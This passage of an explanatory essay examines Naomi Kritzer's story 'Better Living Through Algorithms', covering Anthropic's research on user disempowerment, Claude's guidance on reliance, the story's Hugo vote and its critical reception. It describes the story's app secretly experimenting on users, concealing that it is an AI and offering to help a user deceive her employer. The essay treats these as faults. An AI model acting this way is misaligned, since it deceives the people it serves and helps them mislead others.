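Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has looked for similar problems among its own users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so somebody who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. By this definition, Linnea's false belief about what she has joined matters more than whether she gets worse at planning meals.

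About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance. Some of these users asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first" and worried about running out of messages. About one in 6,000 had severe potential for what the researchers call action distortion, in which users hand over decisions that ought to reflect their values. This category covers people who outsource many decisions in different parts of their lives, so Abelique's keenest users might well fall into it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment. These figures measure risk, not confirmed harm. Because the researchers studied each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether anyone's judgment declined over time.

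Anthropic stresses that these users asked Claude what to do and it told them, so they weren't passively manipulated. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, but less often than average when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with regret. Anyone who judged an app by how pleased people were soon after using it could miss the same problem.

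*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants Claude to handle reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection," such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. If the person has said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and when someone relies on it for emotional support, it should show that it also cares about them having other support.

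Abelique does well by these standards. Linnea says she wants to learn to draw, so it makes her practice and introduces her to other artists. It does worse on honesty. Askell and colleagues want Claude to have no hidden agendas and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Abelique's users have nobody to ask whether it is an AI, since the volunteers who call them don't know either.

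Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document. The company published this version in January 2026, a month after the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, so their results can't show whether the guidance works.

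## How was the story received, and what do readers disagree about?

Clarkesworld's readers voted "Better Living Through Algorithms" the magazine's best short story of the year, according to Locus' *2023 Clarkesworld Readers’ Poll Winners*. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Naomi Kritzer* lists it as a finalist for the Nebula Award and the WSFA Small Press Award. In August 2024 it won the Hugo at the World Science Fiction Convention in Glasgow. Kritzer also won Best Novelette that night for "The Year Without Sunshine," bringing her total to three Hugos. Her first was for "Cat Pictures Please."

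### The Hugo vote

Hugo voters rank the finalists. If no story has a majority of first choices, the counters drop the one in last place, pass each of its ballots to that voter's next choice, and repeat until one story has a majority. Kritzer's story won on the fifth count, according to Glasgow 2024's *2024 Hugo Voting Statistics* (2024).

| Finalist | First choices | Votes in its last count |
|---|---|---|
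| Naomi Kritzer, "Better Living Through Algorithms" | 634 | 843 (won) |
| P. Djèlí Clark, "How to Raise a Kraken in Your Bathtub" | 377 | 481 |
| Aliette de Bodard, "The Mausoleum's Children" | 235 | 297 |
| Rachael K. Jones, "The Sound of Children Screaming" | 220 | 221 |
| Baoshu, "Tasting the Future Delicacy Three Times" | 187 | 259 |
| Han Song, "Answerless Journey" | 165 | 165 |

Another 22 of the 1,840 voters put "No Award" first. Locus' *Complete 2024 Hugo Voting* (2024) says the story "won easily," and the figures support this. It had the most first-choice votes, 257 more than Clark's story, and later choices widened that lead to 362. Its 34.5% of first choices was a larger share than the winner got in any of the other nineteen categories except Best Game.

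The nominating round was closer. Kritzer placed third with 51 nominations, behind Han Song with 69 and Clark with 53. Isabel J. Kim's "Day Ten Thousand," the runner-up in the Clarkesworld poll, missed the ballot by two votes.

### A magazine flooded with machine-written stories

About ten weeks before the story appeared, Clarkesworld stopped accepting submissions because so many were written by AI. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told the New York Times that the magazine typically received about 1,100 submissions a month, as quoted in Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*. By noon on February 20, 2023, when he closed submissions, it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to GPB's *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions*.

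Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word, so a story as long as Kritzer's would earn about $670. Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, quotes Clarke as saying that websites and channels promoting ways to "write for money" tend to send people to magazines that are always open to submissions.

Some reviewers had the magazine's troubles in mind when they read the story. Short SF Reviews' *Better Living Through Algorithms by Naomi Kritzer* began with them and welcomed a story about a more constructive use of AI, although it mistakenly called the narrator a journalist. The timing doesn't show that Kritzer was responding to the flood, and her characters don't use AI to write or draw.

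### Is it hopeful about AI, or about people who stop using it?

In *A positive (maybe?) take on AI?*, a Broken Engines reviewer tired of Frankenstein's monster, HAL 9000 and the Terminator was glad to find an original story about "how AI could go right." A self-described AI pessimist on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, also found the story refreshing. Forum posters aren't a cross-section of readers, so comments like this don't show how many readers agreed.

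Doris V. Sutherland argued for the opposite reading in *How Naomi Kritzer's Science Fiction Strips Away Cyberspace*, published by Women Write About Comics in December 2024. Sutherland reads Kritzer's two winning stories as retorts to "our era of ever-encroaching digitisation." In "The Year Without Sunshine," neighbors who can no longer use WhatsApp paint "Whatsup" on a public noticeboard and post their requests there. Linnea's friendships likewise move from an app to a park, where people use watercolors and pastels instead of drawing tablets or AI image generators. Sutherland concludes that both heroines "left the algorithms behind," Alexis of "The Year Without Sunshine" by necessity and Linnea by desire.

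The essay is right about where the story ends, but "by desire" is too strong, because Linnea drifts away from Abelique without deciding to. She also met Kristin through Abelique. Sutherland acknowledges the irony that an algorithm brings people together in person, so the disagreement is mostly about who deserves the credit.

Doreen, one of two reviewers at the book blog The Frumious Consortium, came closest to reconciling the two readings. In *Hugo Awards 2024* (2024), she said the story shows the benefits of AI, "even if only as temporary aids" to the lives we want. This fits Linnea, who needed the app to start drawing but later resumed without it.

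A commenter on MetaFilter thought Abelique wasn't an AI because it isn't sentient. But Margo explicitly writes in her articles that the lab built an AI. Silverwolf, in *Clarkesworld #200, May 2023*, noted that Kritzer was writing about the kind of AI that already exists, not the sentient machines of older science fiction.

### Is the app friendly or creepy?

Many readers expected a darker story. The person who posted it to MetaFilter summed it up as "Turns creepy, then beneficial/friendly," and a reader on Hacker News thought for a while that it would end like "The Whispering Earring."

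Two reviewers disagree about the app's offer to make Linnea look obedient to her boss. Sutherland thinks it captures the unease of first seeing an online advertisement tailored to you. Reading Reality's *Better Living Through Algorithms by Naomi Kritzer* says the offer wins Linnea over, since no ordinary productivity app would help her lie to her employer. Sutherland was responding to the app having worked out why Linnea installed it, which is unsettling, while Reading Reality was responding to the app taking her side, which is reassuring.

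Reading Reality's review acknowledges that Linnea lets the app invade her privacy, but thinks this really is for her own good. The review also says the app always asks and never demands, overlooking the direct orders it gives.

Several people on MetaFilter wanted to try the story's app. One asked whether it was wrong to be tempted. Another would have preferred a version run by people, for privacy reasons, but conceded that an app might be better able to support someone financially between jobs. A third thought everyone is so overwhelmed by daily decisions that handing some over is bound to appeal.

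Enne, a reviewer on the book site Bookrastinating, described the story as almost "escapism from therapy," because other people take over the hard work of knowing what you need and getting you to do it. The reviewer wondered whether life might be better if everyone had that much support. A Hacker News commenter was more wary and called the app a totalitarian sort of force, though not a repressive one, but also liked how it got people out of their routines. The commenter compared it to the summer of 2016, when Pokémon Go sent players wandering around cities and some of them met.

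Readers also compared the story with "Maneki Neko," the television dramas *Person of Interest* and *Mrs. Davis*, Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* and the interactive primer in Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*. In *Mrs. Davis*, a nun sets out to destroy an AI that people all over the world obey. One MetaFilter commenter accused Kritzer of taking the show's basic concept. This is unlikely, because the series began in April 2023, only weeks before the story came out.

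### Is it too slight?

One reader on Hacker News called the story a "nothing burger" with the kind of ending people love to read. Someone asked for a better recommendation and was given Ted Chiang's "Exhalation." *Reviewing the 2024 Hugo Award Finalists* called the story charming but "fluffy." It correctly predicted that the feel-good mood would win the story the Hugo, but doubted that the story would affect the history of the genre. Reading Reality gave it a B+ and found it enjoyable but not very deep.

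Doreen's colleague at The Frumious Consortium disagreed, writing that the story doesn't make a show of wrestling with weighty issues, "and yet wrestle it does." The issues include what makes people happy, how they let technology into their lives, and how online communities grow and decline. Kritzer leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, which may be why some think she has little to say.

The story also has little conflict. Nobody is in serious danger, and the mystery of who runs the app has an undramatic answer. Sutherland writes that the big twist is the lack of one. When a MetaFilter reader asked what made the story a success, another replied that they didn't care much about plot or character growth and enjoyed spending time with likeable people in a likeable world.

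The story's ordinariness also made it convincing. At least two readers on Hacker News took it for a true account of a real app, one of them until they saw a mention of the Hugo nominations. Another looked for Abelique in an app store, and a fourth wished it could be downloaded and picked up a sketchbook instead. These reactions suggest that Kritzer made the app attractive enough for people to want it, though they don't refute the criticism that the story is slight, since a believable story can still have little to say.

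Several bloggers who reviewed the finalists liked Kritzer's story but preferred another. Doreen put Baoshu first, Broken Engines would have voted for Jones, and both Reading Reality and Doreen's colleague ranked Clark above Kritzer. Among voters, Kritzer was the most popular first choice and also a popular second or third choice. In the official count, she gained 209 votes as other finalists were eliminated, while Clark gained 104.

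### Who ruins Abelique?

A commenter on Hacker News found it "extremely believable" that sales and marketing would bring down something as useful as Abelique. Another, who claimed to have designed features at Facebook, replied that the same thing had happened there. In this account, staff talked about community and happiness, never revenue, until influencers took over and managers began blocking features that might interfere with viral posts. Nobody can check this anonymous story, but it shows why the app's decline felt familiar.

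Marketing is only part of the problem in Kritzer's story. Outsiders promote the shakes and sales schemes, and nothing suggests that the lab invited them or made money from them. But the lab failed to keep them out, and because the app arranges the calls, a recorded advertisement in place of Linnea's wake-up call is also a failure of the system. Kristin had tired of the app's instructions and might have left even if nobody had tried to sell her anything.

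Reading Reality argues that apps stay viral only briefly because people are predictable, and it doesn't blame anyone in particular for the app's decline. This explains why the newcomers lose interest, but it plays down how much the scams damage Linnea's trust in the calls.

Short SF Reviews blamed "a few bad people" and compared them to people who misuse AI tools today. Clarkesworld's own experience fits the comparison well. The magazine was open to submissions from anyone and paid good rates, which attracted people looking for easy money. They sent so much that it had to close submissions to everyone. Abelique's community was similarly open. But Clarkesworld's spammers used AI to produce their submissions, whereas the culprits in the story exploit a network of human volunteers that an AI has built.

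### Have AI safety researchers used the story?

There is little sign that the story has influenced research on AI safety, and no prominent essay or paper in the field appears to discuss it.

Kritzer's story would fit most naturally on a page of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems behave as intended. RogerDearnaley (2024), in *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, calls for stories about AI characters who behave well, so that developers can train language models on them. A model trained on the stories might need only a short prompt to imitate the characters. This is a more literal version of Kritzer's belief that imagined futures help bring real ones about. Links to existing fiction are welcome on the page, with notes on anything that would need changing, but Kritzer's story isn't among the nine posts listed there, the latest of which is from January 2026. Judging by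 their titles, most of these posts are about how to train or understand AI models and aren't stories.

"Better Living Through Algorithms" would be an awkward choice for this purpose. Readers see the AI only through pop-ups, scripts and suggestions, so the story would teach a model very little about how a good AI reasons. It would also teach the model that a good AI can experiment on people without telling them and help an employee mislead her boss. "Cat Pictures Please," which is listed in the "Sci-Fi" directory of Gwern Branwen, who often writes about AI, has an AI narrator that explains its reasoning, but a developer would need to add a note about the narrator's treatment of Bob.
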